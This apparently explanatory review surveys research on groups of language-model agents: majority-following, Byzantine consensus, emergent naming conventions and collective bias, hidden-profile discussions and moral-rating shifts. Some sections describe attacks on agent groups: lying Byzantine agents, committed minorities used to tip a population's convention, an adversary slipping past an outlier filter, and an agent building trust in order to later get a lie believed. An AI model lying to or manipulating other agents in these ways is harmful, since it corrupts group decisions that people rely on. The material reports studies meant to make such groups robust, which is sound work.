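For three of the models, the researchers varied the group size from 20 to 500 agents. As the groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, whereas in most of the older models it had fallen. A constant majority force would still limit how large a group could reach agreement, because the threshold rises with group size, but a modest increase in the force raises that limit considerably. By the formula above, a force of 3 is enough for about 400 agents and a force of 4 for about 3,000.

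These tests covered only three models, run with little or no step-by-step reasoning, but they show that a weakening majority force isn't a general property of language models.

### How a group keeps its agreement

The letter experiment stops as soon as a group is unanimous, so it doesn't test whether the agreement lasts. The fitted rule predicts that it would. In a unanimous group of 50 with β = 3, each agent would choose the other option about once in 400 turns, so this would happen somewhere in the group about once every eight rounds. At its next turn, the agent would see the 49 others in agreement and almost certainly rejoin them. Following the majority therefore corrects single errors, whereas in the ten-agent stag hunt one slip could make everyone switch to hare.

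However, sustained pressure can overturn an agreement. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which always supported one position, to groups of 50 ordinary agents running on Gemma 3 27B, and later removed them. In a dispute over gender and biological sex, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the opposite position, and it stayed there after they were removed. When the topic was energy, the group went back to favouring renewables once the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

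The difference depends on how strong the model's own preference is compared with the majority force. In the formula, the preference counts as an extra lead for the favoured option. With β = 2, a group can keep supporting the less favoured option if the preference is equivalent to a lead of less than about 0.27. If the preference is stronger, the group drifts back to the favoured option. Where the preference was weak, stubborn agents numbering less than 10 per cent of the ordinary agents sometimes changed the outcome permanently.

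The agents in these groups have no memory, so the group's history survives only in the list of current choices, which each agent reads and then helps to reproduce. Restarting the agents one by one would therefore leave the agreement in place, but resetting the list could undo it.

### Stakes, networks and mixed groups

De Marzo cautions in Dolan's article *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026) that "majority-following is a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself." The choice of letter had no right answer, no agent gained or lost by the outcome, and no agent knew anything the others didn't. When agents hold private facts, following the majority can keep the group from using them, which is a problem for groups that pool information.

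De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make agreement easier. This is plausible when all agents want the same outcome, but rewards can also give agents conflicting preferences. Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested such a conflict with a game in which connected agents are paid only if they all agree on one of two colours, but differ in which colour pays them more. Groups running on six open models agreed less often than people in comparable experiments, and only when their messages reached the whole network. Groups running on OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement when agents could message only their neighbours, and even when they couldn't send messages at all.

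All of these models agreed less often in highly clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are mostly connected to one another, possibly because the agents in each cluster settle on their own colour and see few choices from outside it. The letter experiment couldn't reveal this because every agent saw every other agent's choice. In a real codebase or market, agents usually see only part of the group, so a limit measured when agents see every choice may be too optimistic.

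The groups in the letter experiment also consisted of copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), 12 agents on a larger model and 12 on a smaller one from the same family had to settle on a label, and the smaller model's agents changed position more than the larger model's. Agreement in a mixed group may therefore mean that some members have given way to others. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the group is right. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents and found that, for four of the eight models tested, the populations confidently adopted false claims.

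### Agreement when some members are faulty

So far every agent has reported its choice honestly. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether through a fault or through malice. The classical theorem holds that *N* agents can guarantee agreement among the honest ones despite *B* Byzantine members if and only if

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1

Three agents can't guarantee agreement if one of them is Byzantine. Suppose A and B are honest, and C sends them different messages. When A and B compare notes, each finds that the other reports a different message from C, and can't tell whether C or the other agent is lying. Adding a fourth, honest agent lets them settle the matter by majority.

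In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a similar task. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a reason, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

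Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. Most failures were timeouts. Telling Qwen3-14B agents that some members might be malicious, when none were, reduced their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. Adding a single Byzantine agent to eight honest ones lowered success much further, usually because the group didn't finish and seldom because it settled on a wrong number.

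Four agents often fail here, although 30 Llama agents can agree on a letter. Part of the difference may be ability, since the four agents use small models, but the task is also harder. Four agents choosing from 51 numbers will usually start with four different ones, which leaves no majority to follow. They also have to recognise that they have agreed and vote to stop.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared such agents with the theorem. They put 15 honest agents, running on the very small Llama 3.2 3B, in a group with a growing number of Byzantine agents that tried to pull the others towards very high or very low numbers. The theorem allows for up to seven Byzantine agents in this case. In one set of tests, with ten runs for each number of Byzantine agents, the honest agents agreed in seven runs with no Byzantine agents, one run with two, and three runs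 with four. Results varied widely between sets, and giving the agents more rounds didn't reliably help.

This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that some procedure would work but doesn't guarantee that a given group of agents will find it. Anand and Pappas therefore supplied part of such a procedure in ordinary program code. Before each agent sees the proposals, the code sorts them and removes the *B* highest and the *B* lowest. If the proposals are 2, 22, 24, 25, 25, 27 and 49 and *B* is 1, the agent sees only the five from 22 to 27.

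With this filter, the honest agents agreed in nearly every run. It also worked when the researchers removed six numbers from each end but included only four, two or no Byzantine agents. With no Byzantine agents, it raised the success rate from six runs in ten to ten in ten, so the honest agents' own outlying numbers had caused some of the earlier failures. The test was easy, though, because the Byzantine agents proposed numbers towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing numbers within the honest range could get past it.

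Both studies also made the problem easier than the classical one by requiring a Byzantine agent to send everyone the same message. In Anand and Pappas's fully connected groups, all honest agents could therefore have agreed after one exchange by following a fixed rule, such as taking the median of all the proposals, including their own. They would all have applied the rule to the same numbers and got the same result. Acting alike kept agents stuck in the number-guessing game, but here it would have produced agreement. The agents failed because nobody had given them a common rule and they didn't settle on one themselves.

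## Group preferences that single agents do not show

A group of agents choosing between two equally good names may settle on the same one nearly every time, even if no agent favours either name when tested alone. The letter experiment couldn't reveal this because it swapped its options at random. The naming game keeps the names fixed, so it shows both whether a group agrees and which name it favours.

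### The naming game

In the naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population, and each chooses a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Agents earn no points for agreement across the whole population.

Researchers had already run this game with people and with simple simulated agents. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Before each choice, the prompt listed the agent's last five games, with both players' choices and the points. It described a two-player game and didn't mention that partners changed or that there was a wider population.

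Populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on one letter by about population round 15 when they ran on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 2 populations took longer. In the team's later work, a population round has as many games as there are agents, so each agent plays two on average. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents needed a similar number of rounds. In the letter experiment, by contrast, the majority force of most older models weakened as groups grew. One possible reason for the difference is that each agent in these populations reads only its last five games, so its prompt doesn't get longer as the population grows.

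### Three rounds with four agents

Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B chooses between the names Q and M after each of the most likely short histories. With no history, it chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with a fair coin. After one match, it repeated the name 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one mismatch, it switched to its partner's name 97.3 per cent of the time.

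These two habits alone can't bring a population to agreement. When an agent using Q meets one using M, each adopts the other's name, so the number of agents using each name stays the same. One name can become more common only through exceptions to these habits and the way agents respond to longer histories.

Suppose four agents play three rounds, and in the second round each follows its most likely reply:

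| Round | First pair | Second pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A chooses Q, B chooses M | C chooses Q, D chooses M | Two mismatches |
| **2** | A chooses M, D chooses Q | C chooses M, B chooses Q | Two mismatches |
| **3** | A and C each choose M with probability 0.549 | B and D each choose M with probability 0.848 | M is ahead |

After two rounds the names M and Q are level, and the histories of A and C mirror those of B and D. A then chooses M with probability 0.549, while B chooses Q with probability 0.152. These probabilities would be equal if the model treated the names alike. As a result, all four agents choose M in the third round with probability 0.549² × 0.848², or 22 per cent, and all four choose Q only 0.5 per cent of the time. Once all four have matched on M, each has a recent success to repeat.

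Across the eight most likely histories after two games, the average chance of choosing M is 56.3 per cent. This small advantage grows because agents that choose M now meet more partners who also choose it. They therefore match more often, and matching makes them repeat the choice.

### Collective bias without individual bias

The researchers ran 40 populations of each model with the same two names:

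| Model | Single agent with no history chooses M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the single-agent figures differs significantly from 50 per cent. Flint Ashery and colleagues use the term collective bias for the populations' systematic preference for one of several equally good options. The evidence for it is very strong in the Llama models but weak in Claude, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8 per cent of the time. The preference also depends on the names available. Llama 3 populations always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

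Some collective preferences start with the individual agents. When single agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the populations. However, a developer would not find the bias between Q and M by asking one agent for a letter, even thousands of times.

Instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, doesn't seem to cause these group preferences. A version of Llama 3.1 without this tuning chose between two random strings almost evenly at first, but by its second game it picked one of them 63 per cent of the time.

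### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one name and added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the whole population to that other name.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
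| **Llama 3 70B** | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the name Q for M without any committed agents. In the Llama 3 population, one committed agent in 48 could move everyone from Q to M, but moving them back took six. A convention's stability therefore depends on which name the population has adopted. *Indirect tipping*, a 2026 study of committed minorities, treats them as a way to attack populations of AI agents.

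These thresholds are approximate. Each comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3, and for most models the minority had only 30 population rounds to succeed. A smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

In comparable experiments with people, the threshold at which a minority could overturn a convention was about 25 per cent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) was able to estimate this threshold for seven of twelve models. It was 20 per cent for two of them and 30 per cent or more for the other five. In two further models, no minority tested overturned the convention. A threshold measured in people, or in one model, is therefore a poor guide to the threshold in another model.

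### Preferences that interaction amplifies, creates or reverses

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to much larger populations and to words with social meaning. It tested eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", on four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B.

They measured individual bias without sampling thousands of answers. Before a model writes a word, it gives every candidate a score. The researchers took the scores *w*₁ and *w*₂ of the two allowed words and converted them into a probability:

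P(word 1) = e^(*w*₁/*T*) / [e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*)]

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and was set here to 0.5. For example, if one word's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, the model chooses that word about 55 per cent of the time. An agent's individual bias is this probability when its memory is empty. Flint and colleagues count an agent as neutral only if the probability is less than one percentage point from 50 per cent.

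They then repeated the calculation for every possible memory. A game with two words to choose from has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five games has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. A simulation can store these probabilities in a table and use them to draw each agent's next choice without running the language model, which makes populations of thousands feasible.

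Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared this shortcut with real answers in an earlier version of the paper, released under the same title. For Phi-4 and the pair "his" and "her", they sampled 1,000 answers for each of 64 histories. The two methods differed significantly in four cases, about as many as chance would produce.

In populations of 24, interaction changed the agents' preferences in three ways. Llama and GPT-4o provide an example of each:

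- Amplification: single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations settled on "Mexican" more often than single agents chose it.
- Creation: single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African".
- Reversal: single agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations favoured "gay".

The simple simulated agents in the standard theory of the naming game can only amplify a preference, because their bias doesn't change with experience. A language model's bias depends on its history, as it did for agents A and B, so a group of models can settle on a convention that their first choices don't predict.

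The direction of the group preference also depends on the model. Single agents had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his" in all four models, but Qwen and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

### One pair of words at four group sizes

GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African" shows how much the number of agents matters. The last column gives the typical chance variation in the first choices, calculated as 0.5/√*N* for *N* neutral agents.

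| Agents | Runs that ended on "African" | Typical variation in the first split |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | about 50% (neutral) | – |
| **3** | 59.9% | ± 29 points |
| **10** | 72.0% | ± 16 points |
| **100** | 98.1% | ± 5 points |
| **1,000** | 100% (rounded) | ± 1.6 points |

The first few choices in a group of three are mostly luck, and whichever word gets ahead soon fills every agent's memory. In a group of a thousand, early luck nearly cancels out, so the model's slight tendency to favour "African" after certain histories decides the result.

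Going from 10 agents to 100 raises the share of runs that end on "African" by 26 percentage points, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only about 2, because almost every run with 100 agents already ends that way. Detecting this bias reliably would take about 200 runs with groups of three. With groups of 100, there would be a more than 80% chance that ten runs would all end on "African".

Above a critical group size, every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. This size is two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Group size can also change which word wins. With Llama, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested only smaller groups would miss it.

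### Why large groups become predictable

To explain this, Flint and colleagues use a mean-field analysis, which treats the population as infinitely large so that chance drops out. Let *x*ₖ be the fraction of agents whose memory is in state *k*. It changes over time as

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term covers agents that leave state *k* by playing another game and remembering it, and the second covers agents that enter state *k*. An agent in state *i* meets one in state *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the first agent's memory is in state *k* after the game. Each of the 1,365 states has its own equation, and every *P*ₖ comes from the table of stored probabilities.

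The population stops changing when the two terms are equal for every state. Full agreement on a word is such a point if agents who remember only that word never choose the other. The agreement lasts if the population returns to it after a few agents deviate. The largest eigenvalue at that point, λ, is the rate at which a small disturbance grows (if λ is positive) or fades (if it is negative). The threshold is therefore 0, rather than 1 as it was for discussions, where λ was a factor per round.

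For Llama, the earlier version reports λ = 0.255 when everyone says "straight" and λ = −0.060 when everyone says "gay". A small group of dissenters from "straight" therefore doubles after about 2.7 games per agent (ln 2/0.255), while a small group of dissenters from "gay" halves after about 12. Large populations end on "gay" because only that agreement is stable. When the choice is between "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable for Llama, and large populations stay mixed.

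GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African" is different because both agreements are stable, with λ at −0.616 and −0.918, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. A population with empty memories starts in the basin of "African". In a small group, a few chance choices can move the population into the basin of "White", but in a large group they almost never do.

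A large GPT-4o population that has already agreed on "White" should therefore keep using it. Predicting what a large population will do requires knowing its history as well as its model.

### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the original study may not show conventions arising spontaneously. Their first objection is that, after a match, the study's code reduces each agent's list of names to the one that matched. This makes another match on that name more likely whatever the language model does.

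Barrie and Törnberg's second objection is that the models may have read about such games in training and be reproducing the known result. They showed the game's rules to fourteen models, ten times each, and asked whether they recognised the set-up, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that everyone would converge, though the models did less well on this question. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the names wouldn't help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game.

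*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the rule that deletes rival names as a standard part of the naming game. The rule treats all names alike, so it can't explain why a population favours one. Later work by Flint and colleagues gives a stronger answer, because their model has no such rule. An agent's memory drops only its oldest game, and the populations still agree in nearly every case.

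Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that knowing the game from training data doesn't tell an agent which name will win. When they asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. A model with that belief would stick to the first name that worked, which would hinder wider agreement because different pairs start with different names. The researchers also argue that if models were following a memorised script, a committed minority couldn't overturn a convention, and Llama 3.1 wouldn't abandon Q when there was no such minority.

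The argument about minorities is the weaker part of the reply. A model that had learned from textbooks to match its partner's recent choices would also switch if its partners kept choosing something else. Knowledge of the game may therefore partly explain why populations agree, but it doesn't explain why they agree on M rather than Q, or why two models with the same individual preference settle on opposite words.

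How much the dispute matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. Researchers who use language models to study how human societies form conventions need to know whether the models are repeating published findings. But developers have to deal with the group's preference wherever it came from, because the deployed agents have the same training.

### Choosing which groups to test

City St George's, the university of two of the researchers, says that "testing a single group size is not enough". A developer who plans to run 200 agents should test groups of 200 as well as smaller ones, and should start some groups with an existing convention, because agents may not always start with an empty memory.

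As in the letter experiment, a developer can predict the group's behaviour by testing one agent on made-up histories, but only if there are few enough histories to list. With two words and a memory of five games, there are 1,365 possible histories. With ten words, each game has 100 possible outcomes, so there are more than ten billion. Nobody can list all the histories of an agent that writes code, so for most real tasks developers will have to run actual groups.

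Anyone planning to use a group of agents will also have to test that kind of group. Every population in these studies consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) has begun to relax the second condition by placing agents with the same stored probabilities on networks. Flint and colleagues also had agents briefly explain their choices to each other in one version. Interaction still created preferences that grew stronger with group size, but more testing is needed to show whether it can also reverse preferences when agents explain their choices.

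The results show that finding no bias in one agent, or in a group of three, is weak evidence that a group of a hundred will have none. This doesn't mean that a group of agents screening job applicants would discriminate. The word pairs were chosen for their social meaning, but the game gives them no context, and neither word is a better answer.

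## How groups pool information and change their judgements by talking

Many of the questions that agents discuss have a right answer, unlike the choice of a name. If each agent knows something the others don't, a group that pools its facts can do better than any member could alone. This works only if the agents mention what only they know and the others believe them.

### A hidden profile with four agents

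In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone shares favour the wrong option, and the facts that single members hold reveal the right one. Psychologists have used such tasks since 1985 to study groups of people. Suppose four coding agents must choose between two databases, A and B, and every fact counts equally:

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| A is faster | A | All four agents |
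| A has better documentation | A | All four agents |
| A has more users | A | All four agents |
| B uses less memory | B | Agent 1 |
| B is easier to back up | B | Agent 2 |
| B has a cheaper licence | B | Agent 3 |
| B handles large files better | B | Agent 4 |

All four agents know the same three facts in favour of A, and each knows a different fact in favour of B. They all vote for A, even though the seven facts together favour B by four to three. Talking about A's speed, documentation and users changes nothing, because every agent has already counted them. Adding voters with the same kind of evidence wouldn't help either, because under the jury theorem, larger groups do better only if each member is right more often than not.

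Sharing only some of the private facts isn't enough to make the whole group prefer B. After agents 1 and 2 share theirs, both still count three facts for A and two for B, while agents 3 and 4 count equally many for each. Once agent 3 shares its fact, agent 4 prefers B, but the others do so only after agent 4 shares its own. An agent that shares its fact early therefore sees no votes change, which gives the rest little reason to share theirs.

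Shared facts also come up more often, because more agents can mention them. If each agent has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a shared fact comes up 76 per cent of the time and a private one 30 per cent. All four private facts come up together in less than 1 per cent of discussions.

### Fifteen models on 65 hidden profiles

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these two facts rule out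 the bridge, but the river level looks harmless to an agent that hasn't heard about the dam. The other two private facts rule out the tunnel in the same way, leaving North Hill, which still has a driveway. An agent may keep quiet about a crucial fact because it can't tell that the fact matters.

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks. Li and colleagues tested 200 candidates on GPT-4.1 agents before any discussion. They kept the 57 that the agents got right at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own. Groups therefore usually start out wrong, but the filter doesn't determine whether discussion will correct them.

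Averaged over fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 per cent, which was still 31 percentage points below its score with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. The GPT-5 models reasoned well alone but did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, so a developer couldn't have predicted how the groups would rank by testing their members individually.

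Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

People scored lower than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts, but they were better at pooling facts through discussion. Discussion closed just over half of the gap between people's initial scores and their scores with all the facts, while GPT-4.1 closed less than a third of the corresponding gap. The comparison covers only three tasks and one model, which several newer models have since replaced.

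Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 10.8 per cent after five rounds to 23.3 per cent after fifteen, then fell to 13.3 per cent after twenty, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger groups did worse, with groups of three right 51.4 per cent of the time and groups of seven 2.3 per cent. Li and colleagues used different tasks for each group size, and only five for groups of seven, so the tasks may explain part of the decline.

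### Whether agents fail to share facts or to use them

A group can fail because agents never share their private facts, or because they ignore the facts others share. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues had a program add everything an agent knew to its first message. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed because agents did not share what they knew.

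Telling agents to share everything worked less well, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to 46.7 per cent on the three tasks used for testing prompts. Adding an agent that summarised each round helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a great deal (71.3 per cent) but GPT-4.1 much less (24.1 per cent), since a summary can only include what agents have already said.

An agent that knows eight short facts can easily share them all, but one that has read a large codebase can't fit all of it in a message. Li and colleagues therefore tried a lighter procedure. In each of two rounds, every agent gives one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and remaining uncertainty before voting. The procedure raised accuracy to between 73 and 80 per cent in the three models tested, without telling the agents that their facts differed.

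The size of the gain is uncertain, because the ordinary groups did much worse on these 18 tasks than on the full benchmark. Without the procedure, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3 per cent on the 18 tasks and 55 per cent on the full benchmark. With the procedure, it scored 72.7 per cent, well above both figures.

### Agreeable and contradicting agents

Agents that agree readily may settle on the wrong option before the private facts come up. Agents that contradict one another may never settle at all. Li and colleagues tested both tendencies by changing GPT-4.1's instructions:

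| Instruction | Agents with the right answer (%) | Groups with a majority for the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Be very cooperative** | 24.2 | 23.3 |
| **Be confrontational** | 1.7 | 0 |
| **Be very confrontational** | 25.8 | 0 |
| **Others may know different facts** | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| **Share all your information** | 46.7 | 46.7 |

The very confrontational agents gave the right answer about as often as the very cooperative ones, but no confrontational group ever had a majority for it. Such a group reaches no judgement, so it fails the completeness requirement of the consistency standard. The cooperative groups usually reached a judgement, but it was usually wrong. Telling agents what they might be missing improved accuracy more than changing how agreeable they were.

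A few dissenters among agreeable agents might combine the advantages of both. Li and colleagues told between none and all of the agents in groups of four to oppose the others:

| Model | Accuracy with no dissenters (%) | Best number of dissenters | Accuracy with that number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 23.3 | 1 | 49.2 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 33.3 | 4 | 58.3 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 0 | 2 or 3 | 36.1 |
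| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 88.9 | 0 | 88.9 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 66.7 | 3 | 77.8 |

One dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 30.6 per cent, so a developer could not safely recommend one number of dissenters for all models. Picking the best of five arrangements after seeing the results also overstates the benefit of dissent, especially with so few tasks.

### Anthropic's test of newer models

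At least one newer model can do much better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a hidden-profile test of its own models, with 400 episodes per model. In each episode, four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. A majority chose the right option in about 85 per cent of episodes with Mythos 5 agents, but in only 17 to 36 per cent with the other models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

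If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three would choose the right option 31 per cent of the time. With most of the models, groups did about as well as that or worse, although their members had all the necessary facts between them. With 400 episodes, chance could move each figure by at most about five points, so it does not explain Mythos 5's lead.

Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models perform better in groups. Li and colleagues, who tested more families of models, found no reliable link between group performance and either a model's size or its accuracy when reasoning alone. These results differ less than they seem to, because Anthropic's agents all scored near 100 per cent when working alone, so those scores did not predict that one model would do so much better in groups.

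In Anthropic's account, sharing a fact is also not enough. The agent that holds it has to recognise its importance and keep raising it after the others seem to agree. The others then have to accept it from a single source, which a cautious agent might not do.

### A listener with one lying source

Anthropic tested caution in a separate experiment. A listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scouts, which are scripts, not language models. The scouts report overlapping parts of the truth, and one lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a source might be unreliable.

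Suppose route 1 takes 40 minutes and route 2 takes 36. Two scouts correctly report 40 minutes for route 1, but a third lies and reports 20. The average is about 33 minutes, so a listener that averages the reports takes route 1, which is slower. A listener that notices the third report conflicts with the other two can discard it and take route 2.

Anthropic used two ways of weighing the scouts' reports as baselines. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once its contradictions with two others identify it as the liar. Across the scenarios tested, newer models came closer to the better baseline. On the route decisions, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

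Because the scouts are scripts, a developer can find this weakness by testing one agent. The hidden-profile failure is harder to find that way because it depends on what several agents tell one another.

### Why one level of trust can't fix both failures

It might seem that developers could solve both problems by making agents more trusting or more sceptical. A small calculation shows why they can't. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 to each fact it knows first-hand and a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, to each fact it hears from another agent. In the database example, once everyone has spoken, each agent has three first-hand facts for A, one for B, and three reported facts for B. It prefers B if

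1 + 3*w* > 3

so *w* has to be above 2/3 for the group to get the right answer.

Now suppose A really is the better database, and a faulty agent invents three advantages of B. An honest agent with the same first-hand facts as before does the same calculation, but now needs a *w* below 2/3 to choose A, so any level of trust that lets the group solve the hidden profile also lets the faulty agent mislead it.

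The two cases differ in where the reports come from. In the hidden profile, three agents each report one fact and nobody contradicts them. In the other case, all three claims come from one agent, which others may have caught making a false report before. An agent can use this difference only if it weights each source separately.

### Source weighting, reputation and protected dissent

For independent sources that answer yes-or-no questions, the best weight for a source that is right with probability *r* is

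ln [*r*/(1 − *r*)]

A source that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one that is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.4, and one that is right 50 per cent of the time gets 0. Six of the 60 per cent sources would have to agree to outweigh the 90 per cent one.

The "learn who lies" baseline is a crude version of this rule, since it cuts a source's weight to zero once others have exposed it. It works because the scouts' reports overlap. In a hidden profile, only one agent holds each private fact, so nobody can confirm or contradict it, and a rule that ignored unconfirmed claims would discard the facts the group needs. Overlapping reports can also mislead the group. If three copies of one model make the same mistake, they will contradict the one agent that is right, and the rule will cut that agent's weight to zero.

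Reputation could fill this gap by letting agents judge a source on its record in earlier tasks where someone could check its reports. Anthropic points to human institutions that work this way, such as markets, where a seller caught cheating loses business. But a reputation has to be tied to a particular agent, and Anthropic notes that anyone can copy or repurpose an agent at will. Developers would have to keep the records outside the agents and decide whether a copy, or the same agent on a new model, inherits them. Even then, an agent could build trust with many accurate reports and later use that trust to get a lie believed.

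Protecting dissent means ensuring that a lone agent with contrary evidence is heard. Li and colleagues' dissenters are a poor test of this because they were told to disagree regardless of what they knew. The procedure in which every agent must give a fact and a reason to doubt the leading option is a better test, and it has the best results of any remedy here except full disclosure.

Anthropic offers its remedies as analogies and has not reported testing them. Li and colleagues' agents were all honest, so their results don't show whether a procedure that gets agents to use one another's facts also makes them easier to deceive. An experimenter could test this by including one lying agent in a hidden-profile task and measuring how often the group finds the right option.

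### Moral judgements that shift in discussion

Discussion can also change judgements when nobody has private facts to share. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas in which someone could do the most good by breaking a moral rule, for example by killing one person to save several. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its effect on everyone's welfare, would generally approve of breaking the rule.

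In the solo condition, an agent wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the case for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus, and then each gave a private rating.

Groups were more approving than solo agents in the dilemmas that involved direct, personal harm, such as pushing someone to their death. Their odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high. If 30 per cent of solo ratings were 4 or more, for example, about 44 per cent of group ratings would be. Ratings did not shift significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

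| Model | Odds of a higher rating in groups, compared with solo |
|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 5.2 times |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 3.4 times |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 2.2 times |
| **QwQ** | 2.0 times |
| **Qwen2.5 32B** | 2.0 times |
| **GPT-4.1** | 1.8 times (significant only in groups of three) |

Consensus can't explain this by itself, because agents that compromised on a middle rating would leave the average unchanged. Discussion also didn't simply strengthen the agents' first opinions. Solo agents rated the personal dilemmas below the scale's midpoint of 4 on average, so stronger opinions would have lowered the ratings.

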